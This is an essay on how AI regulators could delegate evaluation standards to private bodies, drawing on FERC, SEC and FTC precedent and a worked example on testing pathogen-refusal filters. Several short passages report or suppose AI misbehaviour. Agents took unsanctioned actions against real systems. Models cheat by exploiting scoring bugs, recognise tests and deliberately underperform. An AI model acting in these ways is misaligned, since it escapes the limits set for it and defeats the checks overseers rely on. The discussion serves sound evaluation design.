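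Brad Carson of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation told Nextgov that the draft turns the current floor on state AI legislation into "a federal ceiling". His criticism is fair with respect to the states' freedom, but the draft is stricter than the state laws in some ways. Its audits would be twice as frequent as those in Illinois, and it would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Zweifel-Keegan says the state laws cap fines at between $1 million and $3 million in total.

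A model's risks cross state lines, so a single national rule makes sense, but only if the federal government enforces it. If Congress enacted the clause in 2027 and CAISI was slow to license evaluators, Illinois might not get its first mandatory audit until 2030. Congress could reduce the risk of this delay by keeping a state's audit duty in force until licensed evaluators were ready to take over.

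Congress could also set a federal minimum and let states go further, much as states keep some authority over the reliability of their electricity. But a stricter state rule about a model would often apply to everyone in practice, because developers would rather not maintain a separate version for one state. New York's legislature would then make decisions for people in Texas, who can't vote for it.

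### Separate bodies for biology, cyber and loss of control

Dividing the work by type of risk is more promising. A biology body would cover biological risk wherever it arose, so it couldn't push that risk into another body's jurisdiction. Each body could also hire the specialists it needs, such as people who know how to run trials with novices for biology, or how to break into networks for cyber.

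But a biology body only partly resembles an interconnection. When the Western council writes a weak rule, its own members may lose electricity. The staff of a biology body are no more exposed to an engineered pathogen than anyone else, so they have no special incentive to be careful. Their advantage is expertise, which justifies due weight but not a presumption.

The risks also overlap. Schwab and colleagues recount that in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Such a case could fall to the cyber body, because an agent attacked a computer system, or to the body for loss of control, because nobody had told the agent to attack. If the regulator hasn't decided in advance which body is responsible, each may leave the case to the other.

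The bodies would also be testing the same model, so if the biology body makes a developer retrain it, the cyber body's earlier results may no longer hold. The central standards body should therefore decide when a change requires new tests across all risks. It should also set common rules for sample size and reporting, so that a result of "no material uplift" means much the same in each field. Penalties and decisions to suspend a model should stay with the regulator, because withdrawing a model over one risk makes it unavailable for every use.

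### Bodies for medicine, finance and other sectors

A sector body can more closely resemble an electrical interconnection when it regulates a finished system. If a medical regulator approves a weak test for diagnostic software, most of the harm falls on patients, whom the regulator exists to protect. Such a body could reasonably propose standards, qualify evaluators and enforce the rules for systems used only in its sector. If the sector body covers the whole sector, the standards body could also presume that delegating this work to it is appropriate, as NERC and FERC must presume for the Western council.

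A sector regulator has much less to contribute on the underlying model. A hospital regulator that tests diagnostic software wouldn't learn whether the model beneath it could help someone make a pathogen. Many governments nevertheless rely on existing regulators. Four in five of the institutions that Schwab and colleagues mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and most duties fell on those who use or sell AI systems rather than those who build the models.

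Sectors can also leave a common regime. The European Commission has proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where the Act's main high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. The TÜV-Verband, which lobbies for German testing companies, objects in its press release *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* that legislators had agreed only in May to keep these devices fully covered. Its members earn money from testing, but the concern is reasonable because it is unclear how much of the lost protection the Commission would restore through medical law.

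| Possible delegate | Work it could take on | Work to keep central | Presumption in its favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| State or country | Qualifying evaluators under common criteria, inspections, local enforcement | Tests and thresholds for models, decisions to suspend a model | Only that an evaluator it has qualified is fit to work elsewhere |
| Body for one type of risk | Proposing standards, qualifying specialist evaluators, running tests | Common rules on samples and reporting, incidents that span several risks, penalties | None, though its expertise deserves weight |
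| Sector body | Standards, evaluators, testing and enforcement for systems used only in that sector | Anything about the underlying model | That the sector's work should go to it, if it covers the whole sector |

### Shopping for the most lenient body

A company that needs a European assessment can generally choose any notified body in the Union, and the certificate gives it access to the whole market. A country that designated a lax body could therefore attract business from companies everywhere, while users in the other 26 countries shared the risk. American states would have the same problem if they had to accept each other's evaluators.

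Europe has common minimum criteria, which are the obvious remedy, but a requirement such as "requisite competence" leaves a lot to the judgment of 27 governments. The Commission plans guidelines on the competence and designation of these bodies, according to an EU document on IPEX, a site where European parliaments exchange documents. Criteria for AI evaluators should be more concrete. For example, evaluators could be required to pass a common test on models with known capabilities.

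Europe also uses peer review, in which national accreditation bodies review one another through a network called European co-operation for Accreditation, according to *AI-Sicherheitszertifizierung*. The reviewers understand the work, but they have a reason to be lenient because they will be reviewed in turn. The central standards body could add a tougher check by sending the same model to evaluators in several regions and publishing how much their results differed.

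Under mutual recognition, each jurisdiction accepts the others' assessments. This saves developers from repeating expensive trials, but without common criteria, a developer can seek approval from the most lenient jurisdiction and have it count in all the others. The European Union may accept assessment bodies from another country only if it has an agreement with that country and the bodies meet EU requirements or equivalent ones.

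A safer arrangement would be for states to accept each other's measurements but decide for themselves whether a model passes. Illinois could take the results of a California biology trial and apply its own threshold. This works only if both states use the same baseline. If the trial compared a new model with Kimi K3, Illinois couldn't use the results to determine how the model compares with internet search.

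### Terms for a delegation agreement

The AI Act's rules on subcontracting, suspension and withdrawal supply many of the terms that a standards body would need in an agreement with a delegate:

1. The agreement lists the tasks and types of system it covers. Everything else stays with the standards body.
2. The standards body remains fully responsible for the delegated work, as a notified body does for its subcontractors. Otherwise each could blame the other for a careless test.
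3. The delegate meets the same rules on independence and security as the standards body, and it doesn't advise the companies it assesses.
4. The delegate hands over any record on request, including what developers gave it. European notified bodies must keep papers on their subcontractors for five years.
5. The standards body can repeat any test or take over any case without the delegate's consent.
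6. If the delegate falls short, the standards body can restrict, suspend or end the delegation, depending on how serious the failure is. The delegate gets a chance to respond first, and it must tell the affected developers within a fixed time. Europe allows ten days.
7. The agreement states what happens to earlier results when a delegation ends. In Europe, a certificate from a body that has lost its designation can stay valid for nine months if the authorities find no risk and another body takes responsibility for it.

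Nine months is too long for frontier models, given how often laboratories release new ones. A few weeks would be more reasonable, but only if someone else is ready to repeat the tests. The standards body should therefore keep enough specialists to run any test it delegates.

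## Reviewing a proposed evaluation standard

After a standards body or one of its delegates drafts a pathogen test, the regulator must decide whether to make it binding. The law should specify in advance what the body must file, who can comment, what legal criteria the regulator must apply, how long it has to decide, what happens if it misses the deadline, and whether it can change the text.

FERC can only approve a grid standard or send it back, and it has no deadline. Congress made different choices for the SEC, which reviews the rules of FINRA and the stock exchanges, and for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition. The FTC reviews the rules of the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private non-profit that writes national rules on doping and racetrack safety under a 2020 law. The law's sponsors closely modeled it on the SEC's oversight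 of FINRA, but Congress did not give the FTC a general power to amend the rules until 2022.

| | SEC | FTC, 2020 to 2022 | FTC since December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal test for a proposed rule | Consistent with the securities law and the SEC's own rules | Consistent with the racing law and rules the FTC has approved | No change |
| Deadline, counted from publication | 45 to 90 days, or up to 240 if the SEC opens formal proceedings | 60 days | No change |
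| If the agency misses the deadline | The rule counts as approved | The rule stays out of force | No change |
| Power over a proposed rule | Approve or disapprove | Approve or disapprove, with recommendations after a disapproval | No change |
| Power over an existing rule | Add, delete or abolish text | Issue an interim rule in an emergency | Add, modify or abolish text |

### What the standards body files

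The SEC's powers come from section 19 of the Securities Exchange Act, codified as *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*. A self-regulatory organization files the text of its rule with a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. That would be far too little for an evaluation standard, because the text might fill only one page and the reasons to trust it are in the data behind it.

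The FTC's *Procedures for Submission of Rules under the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act* (2021) require the racing authority to explain what problem a rule addresses, how the rule would solve it, whom it would affect, and why the authority preferred it to any reasonable alternatives. The authority must attach the scientific data and studies it relied on. Simply asserting that the rule is consistent with the law isn't enough. The authority must also submit these materials at least 90 days before it wants the FTC to publish the proposal, which in practice gives the FTC about 150 days for review instead of 60.

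An AI regulator could copy most of this, but it should also require evidence that the test measures what it claims to measure. Kalkar and colleagues cite two agencies that already ask for this. The Food and Drug Administration, in its guidance, asks for data showing that an analytical procedure suits its purpose. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance covers comparing computer predictions of reactor accidents with experimental data. For a pathogen test, the standards body could run its draft on models whose abilities it already knows and file the results with the regulator.

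Although the test questions would stay secret, someone at the regulator has to read them or hire outside experts to read them under a confidentiality agreement. A reviewer who sees only a public description of a test can't find a mistake in its answer key.

The SEC can also reject a defective filing before the review period starts. It normally has seven business days to tell an SRO that a filing is in the wrong form, or 21 days if the rule is unusually long and complex or raises new issues. An AI regulator should be able to reject a filing for missing evidence as well as for being in the wrong form.

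### Public comment

The FTC published the racing authority's first safety rule on January 5, 2022, and gave the public 14 days to comment. Several commenters asked for more time. In its *Order Approving the Racetrack Safety Rule* (2022), the agency agreed that the requests were reasonable, since it usually allows at least 30 days and often 60. But it had to decide within 60 days of publication, so another 30 days of comment would have left it 16 days to read everything and decide. It approved the rule on March 3, three days before the deadline.

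As a workaround, the FTC encourages the authority to collect comments before it files. This probably improves the drafts, but it lets the authority decide whom to ask and how to interpret the answers. The FTC reduced that risk by posting the earlier comments alongside the proposal. An AI regulator should do the same, and should count its deadline from the close of the comment period. Two weeks is barely enough time for an outside laboratory to read a standard, and too little to try it on a model.

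State racing officials also wanted to see how the authority would charge fees before they judged the safety rule, because they couldn't tell what the whole program would cost. The FTC replied that Congress had set different deadlines for the rules, but it ordered the authority to revisit both within a year and explain how it had dealt with each suggestion it had promised to consider. AI standards would also arrive one at a time. A small developer might be able to afford a biology trial or a cyber test alone but not the full set, so a regulator needs some occasion to review the standards together.

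Other agencies may know more than the regulator about some subjects. Before the SEC approves certain rules about government securities, it must consult the Treasury and respond in writing to any written comments the Treasury makes. An AI regulator could have the same duty to a health agency on biological tests, or to an intelligence agency on tests that concern attackers' methods.

### The legal test

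The SEC must approve a rule if it finds the rule consistent with the securities law, and must disapprove it if it can't make that finding. This puts the burden on the SRO, since the SEC should disapprove a rule if the file is inconclusive. The FTC applies a nearly identical test to racing rules.

A requirement that a standard be "consistent with the law" can be easy to meet. The FTC considered 39 comments on the safety rule and concluded that many had little bearing on its decision because they argued that the rule was unwise, not that it conflicted with the racing law. One group of horsemen sent detailed objections but conceded that these might not be enough for the FTC to disapprove the rule.

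The test works better in racing than it would in most fields because the racing law is so detailed. It names international lists of permitted and prohibited substances and a laboratory standard from the World Anti-Doping Agency. If those documents conflict, the strictest one applies. The authority also can't weaken the anti-doping rules below this baseline unless a separate enforcement agency agrees.

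An AI law that only told developers to test for biological risk would give a reviewer almost nothing to compare a standard with. Even a standard based on a 20-person trial would be consistent with the law. Congress could use a broader test, such as FERC's "just and reasonable", but developers would find it harder to predict whether a standard would pass. A better solution may be to keep the test of consistency with the law and require every evaluation standard to state, with evidence, the smallest danger it can reliably detect. The regulator could then decide whether that was small enough.

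### Deadlines and silence

The SEC has 45 days from publication to approve a rule, disapprove it or open formal proceedings, and can take up to 45 more. If it opens proceedings, it must decide within 180 days of publication, a limit it can extend to 240. If it misses either deadline, the rule counts as approved.

Congress also stopped the SEC from delaying the start of the review period. Once an SRO posts its proposal online, the SEC has 15 days to send the notice to the Federal Register. If the SEC misses that deadline, the review period starts from the day the SRO posted the proposal.

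Approving a proposed standard automatically when the regulator misses its review deadline protects an industry from agency delays, but it's a bad default for AI safety tests. A regulator that certifies outside bodies because it has too few staff will probably miss deadlines for the same reason, and standards it hasn't read would then become law.

The FTC's default is safer when a proposal would weaken a test, since the stricter existing rule stays in force, but worse when a proposal would strengthen one. Congress could let stricter standards take effect if the regulator does not respond, while requiring approval for weaker ones. However, it can be hard to tell whether a proposed standard is stricter. For example, a standard that doubled the number of participants but compared the new model with Kimi K3 instead of internet search could be stricter or weaker, depending on the model. In doubtful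 cases, the regulator should have to approve the change.

Some changes to a standard should take effect without waiting for review. A self-regulatory organization in the securities industry can put a rule into effect on the day it files it with the SEC if the rule only interprets an existing rule, sets a fee or concerns administration. The SEC can then suspend the change within 60 days and open a full review. A standards body for AI could use a similar procedure to replace a leaked question or correct a wrong answer. But replacing half the questions this way could make the test much easier without review, so the law should cap the share of questions the body can change under this procedure.

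### Editing the text

The SEC can rewrite an SRO's existing rules, but it must publish the proposed text and its reasons, let people argue their case in person as well as in writing, and identify the facts it relies on, including its conclusions on any disputed ones. The new text becomes part of the SRO's rules, not a rule of the SEC. Thomas notes that the SEC rarely uses this power.

The racing law as Congress first passed it, the U.S. Code's *Federal Trade Commission oversight* (2020), gave the FTC much less control. When the FTC disapproved a rule, it had 30 days to recommend changes, and the authority could make those changes and resubmit the rule. The FTC itself could write only interim rules, to protect horses or the integrity of races and betting.

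The FTC could not edit the authority's proposals itself, so it tried to get changes by giving instructions. The authority wanted the power to seize any "object" or "device" connected with a violation, and the FTC told it to limit this to items similar to drugs and related equipment. The authority's revised wording kept both terms and limited them in a different way. In September 2022, the FTC approved some of the authority's other changes but repeated its instruction on seizures.

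In November 2022, a federal appeals court held the racing law unconstitutional because the FTC couldn't modify the authority's rules. On December 12, the FTC turned down the authority's anti-doping rule without judging its merits (*FTC order delays launch of HISA Anti-Doping and Medication Control program*, 2022). Later that month, Congress gave the FTC the power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the authority's rules, in the wording of the current U.S. Code. Courts still disagreed about the law in June 2026 (Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update*).

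In a March 2023 order, the FTC explained that its new power let it change only existing rules, so it still had to approve or disapprove a proposal as written. If it likes most of a proposal, it can approve the whole text and then start a separate rulemaking to fix the rest. It soon had reason to change an existing rule. It had approved the anti-doping rule on March 27 with immediate effect, but a court delayed the rule until May 1. The FTC (2023) then moved the date to May 22 to give the industry time to prepare.

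An AI regulator should be able to edit at least parts of a proposal before approving it. It is reasonably well placed to change a pass mark, a publication rule or an expiry date, because these are largely judgments about how much risk the public should bear. It is much less likely to improve the design of a biology trial, so if it objects to the design, it should send it back and explain why.

The threshold and the trial design aren't fully separable. Suppose the regulator cut the smallest uplift that counts as material from one point on an eleven-point scale to half a point. The trial would need about four times as many participants to detect the smaller effect with the same reliability. If the regulator changed the threshold but not the design, the trial would be too small to reliably detect uplift at the new threshold. The regulator should therefore have to ask the standards body how each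 edit would affect the test.

### Why AI test results are hard to trust

Much of the difficulty in reviewing an AI standard comes from errors that a larger sample doesn't fix. If the questions or the scoring rules are wrong, repeating the test makes the result more precise but not more accurate.

Faulty questions are common enough to affect even prominent tests. Epoch AI, a research organization, has had to correct FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI's audits found flaws in SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks. In a test for dangerous knowledge, these errors usually make a model look safer than it is. If a 100-question test on laboratory troubleshooting listed the wrong answer for 15 questions, a model that knows 66% of the material would score about 56%. In STREAM's sample text, a score under 60% is strong evidence against expert-level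 ability, and this model would fall below that threshold only because of errors in the answer key.

Flawed test questions are hard to tell apart from very hard ones because every model gets both wrong. A reviewer should therefore ask for the results on each question and have independent experts answer a sample without seeing the answer key.

An evaluation's scoring can matter as much as its questions. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in about half of its attempts. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depend on how METR scores cheating, such as exploiting a bug in the scoring program instead of doing the task.

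Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task, of which 40 succeed honestly, 20 succeed by cheating and 40 fail. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 50% if the evaluator discards the 20 cheating attempts. If the standard required action at 50%, the scoring rule would determine whether action was required. None of the three rules is obviously right. A model that cheats may lack the skill the task was meant to measure, but an ability to find holes in the scoring program could be dangerous in itself. A standard should specify a rule in advance and require the evaluator to report all three figures.

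Some models also recognize when someone is testing them. If a model refuses a dangerous request because it resembles a test question, the refusal is poor evidence of how the model would respond to a real attacker. A model might also perform below its ability on a capability test. The standards body could check for both problems by making the same requests in a more realistic setting, such as partway through a long working session. A large difference in results would mean that the original test partly measured the model's response to how artificial the requests looked.

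Finally, some benchmarks saturate within months, meaning the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. A saturated test can still show that a model has reached a certain level, but not how far beyond it the model has gone. A 240-day review like the SEC's longest would be a serious problem, because a laboratory releasing a new model every two months or so would release about four in that time.

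### A hypothetical standard, from filing to approval

In a hypothetical example, a standards body proposes a test of the filters that stop a public chatbot from giving detailed help with making a pathogen. Testers try 300 times to get such help, an automated grader reads the answers, and the model passes if the grader finds no harmful ones. The regulator has already decided that filters should fail in no more than 0.1% of attempts, and the law lets it approve a test only if the test can show this with 95% confidence.

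**Filing.** The standards body reports that it ran the test on one model with the filters off and again with them on. The model gave harmful help in 140 of 300 attempts with the filters off, and in none with them on. This is useful evidence that the test can distinguish good filters from no filters, but not that it can distinguish good filters from mediocre ones. The file also leaves out the individual prompts, so the regulator returns it, and the review period starts when the body supplies them.

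**Sample size.** The staff then work out what the regulator could conclude from 300 attempts with no failures. If the filters fail at a rate *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The regulator could therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%, which is ten times its limit. Dividing three by the number of failure-free attempts gives approximately the same bound, so showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 such attempts.

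The chance that a model passes the proposed test shows how weak it is:

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 300 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 74% |

A model that fails five times as often as the regulator allows would still pass more than a fifth of the time. The difference in failure rate matters because attackers can try repeatedly. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once if the failure rate is 1%, and about a 10% chance if it is 0.1%.

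**Comments.** An academic who has seen the confidential annex points out that the 300 attempts consist of 30 prompts, each repeated ten times. If a prompt nearly always gets the same response, the repeats add almost no information, and the test effectively has 30 attempts. Thirty attempts without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

A security company reports that the grader missed half of the harmful answers in a sample that experts had checked, so the lowest failure rate the test can rule out is twice what it appears to be. Another commenter points out that a developer could repeat the test until it passed. With a true failure rate of 1%, ten tries would give it about a 40% chance of at least one clean result. A small developer objects that only a larger competitor offers the required grader.

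The regulator has to answer most of these comments because they bear directly on whether the proposed evaluation can show a rate below 0.1%. If the law were vague and required only that the standard be consistent with it, the regulator might have to set most of them aside, as the FTC did with objections to the safety rule. The small developer's point concerns competition, which a regulator has good reason to judge for itself.

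The regulator sends back the sampling plan and the grader. It also adds a rule that developers must report every attempt at the test, including abandoned ones. It can write this rule without specialist help.

In the meantime, the public has no binding test. FERC handled this problem in 2007 by approving flawed standards and ordering improvements. The regulator could similarly require developers to run the 300-attempt test and publish the results, which would expose a model with no working filters. It would not let anyone call a clean result a pass, because a model with mediocre filters could also produce one.

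For its resubmission, the standards body considers requiring 3,000 attempts with no failures. This would be hard on careful developers, because a model with a true failure rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, would still fail about 26% of the time. The body instead proposes 5,000 attempts with at most one failure, and a new grader that catches 95% of harmful answers and is open to everyone. If the grader's catch rate is exactly 95%, a pass would show that the true failure rate is below 0.1%. The model with a 0.01% failure rate would now fail only about 8% of the time.

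The attempts come at random from a large pool of attacks in several languages, with no prompt repeated. The result therefore applies to attacks like those in the pool, but not to methods nobody had thought of when the body assembled it.

The regulator approves the standard only for the model version, filters and service that were tested. Kalkar and colleagues recommend this kind of limit because a model's risks can change with its configuration and use. If the developer loosens the filters for business customers, it has to test that version separately. The approval lasts six months or until someone demonstrates an effective type of attack that is missing from the pool, whichever comes first.

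### Questions for the reviewer

The example suggests what a reviewer should ask about any proposed standard:

1. What decision will the result support, and what is the smallest danger that would change that decision?
2. How often would the test miss a danger of that size, and how often would it flag a safe model?
3. Has the standards body tried the test on models that should narrowly pass and narrowly fail, or only on easy cases?
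4. Are the attempts or participants really independent of one another?
5. Who has checked the questions, the answer key and the grader, and how many errors did they find?
6. How does the evaluator score cheating, refusals, crashes and abandoned attempts?
7. Does the model behave differently when the test looks less like a test?
8. Which versions, languages, tools and safeguards does the result cover?
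9. Could two competent evaluators follow the text and get different answers?
10. When will the test stop being informative, and who will notice?

Kalkar and colleagues also propose that the evaluator record its plan before testing, document later changes, and report planned tests separately from any further exploration. A standard should require this, because otherwise an evaluator could try several analyses and present the most convenient one as the original plan.

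A weak filing often looks complete. One warning sign is a pass mark with no explanation of why the body didn't set it higher or lower. Another is a filing that reports only average scores, which can hide faulty questions or a single type of attack that always works. A reviewer should be especially suspicious if every current model from the companies that helped draft the standard passes comfortably. Those models may all be safe, but the body should then be able to show that an older or deliberately weakened model fails.

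A filing can also be weak because it claims too much. Kalkar and colleagues suggest separating the criteria that evaluators can already measure from those that still lack a reliable method. A body that admits it has no valid test for a form of loss of control gives the regulator more useful information than one that presents a questionnaire as a test. The regulator could then require developers to report what they know about that risk, without setting a pass mark.

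Rules at the SEC and the FTC generally stay in force until someone changes them, which would be a poor default for AI tests. Each standard should have an expiry date that reflects how quickly its parts become outdated. A rule on reporting uncertainty might last for years, while a set of questions or attacks might last six months. The standard should also expire early if a stated condition is met, such as three developers' models scoring above 95%.

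The standards body should have to file a replacement well before a test expires, or the regulator will face pressure to keep extending the old one. If no replacement is ready, developers should still have to run the expired test and publish the results, but those results shouldn't count as a pass.

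## Deciding how much deference to give

A regulator can review a standard carefully and still disagree with the body that wrote it. Suppose a standards body proposes that every biology trial have at least 200 participants, a university group argues for 500, and the regulator's staff think either number is defensible. The binding number then depends on how far the regulator must defer to the standards body. The law should set the degree of deference in advance, because otherwise each side will argue for whatever degree helps it win.

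### Four degrees of deference

| Degree | Who must prove what | How much evidence it takes | The dispute over 200 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh review | The body must prove that its standard meets the legal test. | Enough to persuade the regulator, with no extra credit for the body's expertise | The regulator does its own analysis and can insist on 500. |
| Due weight | The body must still prove its case, but the regulator must take its technical judgment seriously. | Data and reasons, with the body's expertise tipping close technical questions | The body probably gets its 200, because the question is close. |
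| Rebuttable presumption | A challenger must produce evidence that the standard is wrong. | Either enough to raise a real doubt or enough to prove the point, depending on the law | The body gets its 200 unless the university group can show that trials of this size miss dangerous models. |
| Conclusive acceptance | The body need only prove that it is certified and followed its procedures. | No evidence about the standard's content counts | The body gets its 200 even if the university group is right. |

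The outcome of a case can depend on whether a presumption yields to real doubt or only to proof. For example, the test of a chatbot's filters allows harmful help in at most one of 5,000 attempts, which is meant to show a failure rate below 0.1%. Suppose a university laboratory repeats the test on a chatbot that passed and gets seven failures. That is a good reason to doubt the original result, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot exceeds the limit, since a chatbot with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% would fail seven or more times in about 24% of such tests. Twelve failures would be much stronger evidence, because the same chatbot would fail twelve or more times in only about 0.5% of tests. Seven failures should therefore be enough to defeat the first kind of presumption but not the second.

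An agency can also defer more in practice than its statute suggests. The securities law puts the burden of proof on the self-regulatory organization (SRO) that proposes a rule. But *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC?*, a 2010 article by John Moot in the *Energy Law Journal*, reports that SROs submitted 2,157 proposed rule changes in 2006 and 2007 and that the SEC disapproved none of them. However, the SEC did reject about 12% on procedural grounds, and SROs can withdraw proposals they expect the SEC to disapprove.

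FERC has come close to conclusive acceptance in another part of its work. In 1996 it adopted, without change, all forty standards an industry board had written for business practices on natural gas pipelines. One of its reasons was that the industry would have to do business under them. That reason supports deference when a bad standard mainly inconveniences the companies that wrote it, but it is a poor basis for accepting a pathogen test, because most of the people a weak test endangers had no part in writing it.

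### The FERC and NERC dispute of 2010

Congress told FERC to give due weight to NERC's technical expertise but did not define "due weight." In the proceeding that led to Order 693, NERC asked FERC to defer broadly to any standard developed through its consensus process, in which industry teams write drafts and stakeholders vote on them. FERC refused because a good process can still produce an inadequate standard.

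FERC deferred on some points. Its staff thought NERC's rule for keeping trees away from power lines was too lax, a serious concern after the 2003 blackout. NERC described the technical work behind the rule and argued that the staff's alternative would be exorbitantly expensive. FERC agreed with NERC and cited its duty to give due weight.

But Order 693 also required hundreds of individual changes, and FERC's staff and NERC's drafting teams increasingly disagreed about what the order meant. The conflict peaked when the industry voted down a change FERC had ordered to a standard for rating the capacity of grid equipment. The industry had made the same objections before Order 693 and lost, so FERC saw the vote as a misuse of NERC's process, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Issues Orders Expanding Authority over the Development and Enforcement*. NERC's rules let just over a third of the voters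 block a standard that FERC had ordered (Balch & Bingham's *FERC Issues Order Directing NERC to Modify Rules of Procedure* (2010)).

On March 18, FERC (2010) gave NERC 90 days to propose rule changes that would let it comply with such orders. This was one of nine reliability orders FERC issued that day. Others set deadlines for two overdue revisions, and *Revision to Electric Reliability Organization Definition of Bulk Electric System* (2010) proposed making NERC extend its definition of the grid to all transmission facilities rated at 100 kilovolts or more. FERC also proposed to overrule NERC's interpretation of a transmission planning standard and to remand another standard entirely. Moot points out that FERC did not mention due weight in either of these last two proposals.

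NERC asked FERC to rehear the case, suspend the order in the meantime and hold a public conference. NERC had argued since 2007 that FERC should identify a problem or an objective and leave the requirement to the standards process, because dictating specific language would amount to writing the standard. Joseph Kelliher, a former FERC chairman, went further, arguing that NERC had a duty not to file a standard it believed failed the legal test, even if FERC had ordered one.

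FERC turned NERC down in September in its *Order Denying Rehearing, Denying Clarification, Denying Reconsideration* (2010). It acknowledged that it couldn't prescribe a standard's content, but held that NERC had to respond to a directive and could choose only how. It also admitted that it had given little guidance on due weight, but said that NERC must adequately explain a standard's technical basis, or FERC would have nothing to give weight to. In December, NERC proposed adding a section to its rules for handling FERC's directives, according to Balch & Bingham's *NERC Submits Filing to Revise Rules of Procedure* (2010).

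Moot, a former FERC general counsel who later represented electric utilities, proposes that FERC stop ordering changes to most standards and use that power mainly for broad policy goals and major flaws. Under his test, FERC would approve a standard if NERC had given a rational explanation for it, even if FERC would have chosen differently. He borrows this test from courts' review of federal agencies. FERC could still reject a standard if NERC had relied on improper factors, ignored an important part of the problem, contradicted its own evidence or reached an implausible conclusion. On the scale of deference, the test falls between due weight and a presumption, because NERC would still have to supply the reasons.

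In return, NERC would have to explain its choices better. Moot says NERC's filings sometimes ran to 500 pages or more of drafts, comments and replies, with no clear account of why the drafters had chosen one option over another. He suggests a short summary of the alternatives and, for important standards, a technical report. An AI regulator should require both, however much it defers.

Moot's argument for the test itself is less convincing. He says that NERC and the industry together know more than FERC, that Congress gave NERC the job of drafting standards, and that NERC's process is more open. But courts defer to agencies partly because judges aren't engineers. FERC has engineers, and the statute requires it to make its own finding. Moot concedes that reasonable people could think his test too deferential for this reason.

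The test would cause more trouble in AI. Suppose a standards body proposed biology trials with 60 participants, which could detect only a very large uplift, and explained that bigger trials would cost too much and delay releases. That explanation is rational, so the regulator would probably have to approve the standard even if it considered the risk too high. Moot also credits NERC with letting the companies, customers and state governments affected by its standards vote on them, but most of the people endangered by a weak pathogen test would have no vote.

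A FERC commissioner later said that a new group of orders reflected a more cooperative partnership with NERC, and acknowledged a complaint that more directives would add to NERC's already full workload.

### Susquehanna v. SEC

A 2017 case concerned the opposite problem, that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) deferred too much. The Options Clearing Corporation is the only organization that clears and settles trades in standardized options listed on American exchanges. It is a self-regulatory organization, so the SEC must approve changes to its rules.

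In 2015 OCC asked the SEC to approve a plan to add $222 million to its $25 million in capital reserves, with another $117 million available if needed. The five exchanges that owned OCC would supply the money and in return receive dividends worth about half of its surplus fees. OCC had previously refunded the entire surplus to the firms that cleared trades through it. Two exchanges that didn't own OCC objected that the owners would get a windfall, as did a clearing firm and the trading firm Susquehanna.

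The SEC approved the plan in 2016, calling the dividends reasonable because OCC's board, with help from independent experts, had determined that they were. In *Susquehanna International Group, LLP v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Chief Judge Garland (2017) wrote for a federal appeals court that the SEC had taken OCC's word for it. The SEC did not appear to know who the experts were or to have seen their analysis. It also misdescribed how the plan worked at one point in its order.

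The SEC argued that it could trust OCC's process because the board had approved the plan by a supermajority after negotiation between owners and clearing firms. But only four of the nine directors representing clearing firms voted for it, and the exchanges without shares had no seats on the board. Garland added that if a sound governance structure were enough, the SEC could approve nearly anything OCC proposed. FERC had given NERC much the same answer in Order 693.

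The securities law lets the SEC approve a rule only if it "finds" that the rule is consistent with the law. The court held that the SEC had to make that finding itself, either by critically reviewing OCC's analysis or by doing its own. An AI regulator under a similar law wouldn't have to repeat all of a private body's work. It could approve a standard without rerunning the biology trial behind it, but its staff would have to examine the trial's data and explain why the data support the standard.

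The court left the plan in place while the SEC reconsidered, because reversing it immediately would have been disruptive. In February 2019, three years after first approving it, the SEC rejected the plan in its *Order Disapproving Proposed Rule Change Concerning The Options Clearing Corporation's Capital Plan* (2019). So the closer review changed the outcome. But Davis Polk's *D.C. Circuit Raises the Bar on SEC Review of SRO Rule Filings* (2017) warned that the court's decision could materially slow approvals.

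The decision rests largely on the wording of the securities law. Within constitutional limits, Congress could require an AI regulator to presume that a certified body's standards are sound. But if the law requires the regulator to "find" that a standard is adequate, the regulator can't create that presumption on its own.

### The economics of a biased expert

Economists have studied a simpler version of the regulator's problem, in which a decision-maker faces an expert who knows more but wants a somewhat different result. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such an expert can credibly communicate. Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, compares taking the expert's advice with delegating the decision, using the standard "uniform-quadratic" example.

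The example might apply to AI as follows. A regulator has to set a trigger for action on a scale from 0, the strictest, to 1, the most lenient. The best trigger, *x*, is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale (hence "uniform"). The standards body knows *x* but the regulator doesn't. The regulator's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen trigger and *x* (hence "quadratic"), so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The body wants a trigger that is more lenient than *x* by a fixed amount *b*, its bias.

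If the regulator acts without information, its best choice is the middle of the scale, and its expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If it delegates the decision, the body chooses *x* + *b* and the regulator's loss is always *b*², which is 0.010 for a bias of 0.1.

The regulator could instead ask for advice and make the decision itself. But the body has a reason to exaggerate. If the regulator believed precise reports, the body would report a number 0.1 too high. If the regulator then subtracted 0.1 from every report, the body would add 0.2, and so on, until precise reports became worthless.

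A vague report can still be credible. With a bias of 0.1, the body can credibly convey only whether *x* is above or below 0.3. The regulator then chooses the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for a low report and 0.65 for a high one. When *x* is exactly 0.3, the body wants 0.4, which is equally far from both choices, so it has no reason to misreport whether *x* is above or below 0.3. The regulator's expected loss is 0.031. The low range is narrower than the high one, so the body's report is more informative when it goes against the body's preference for leniency.

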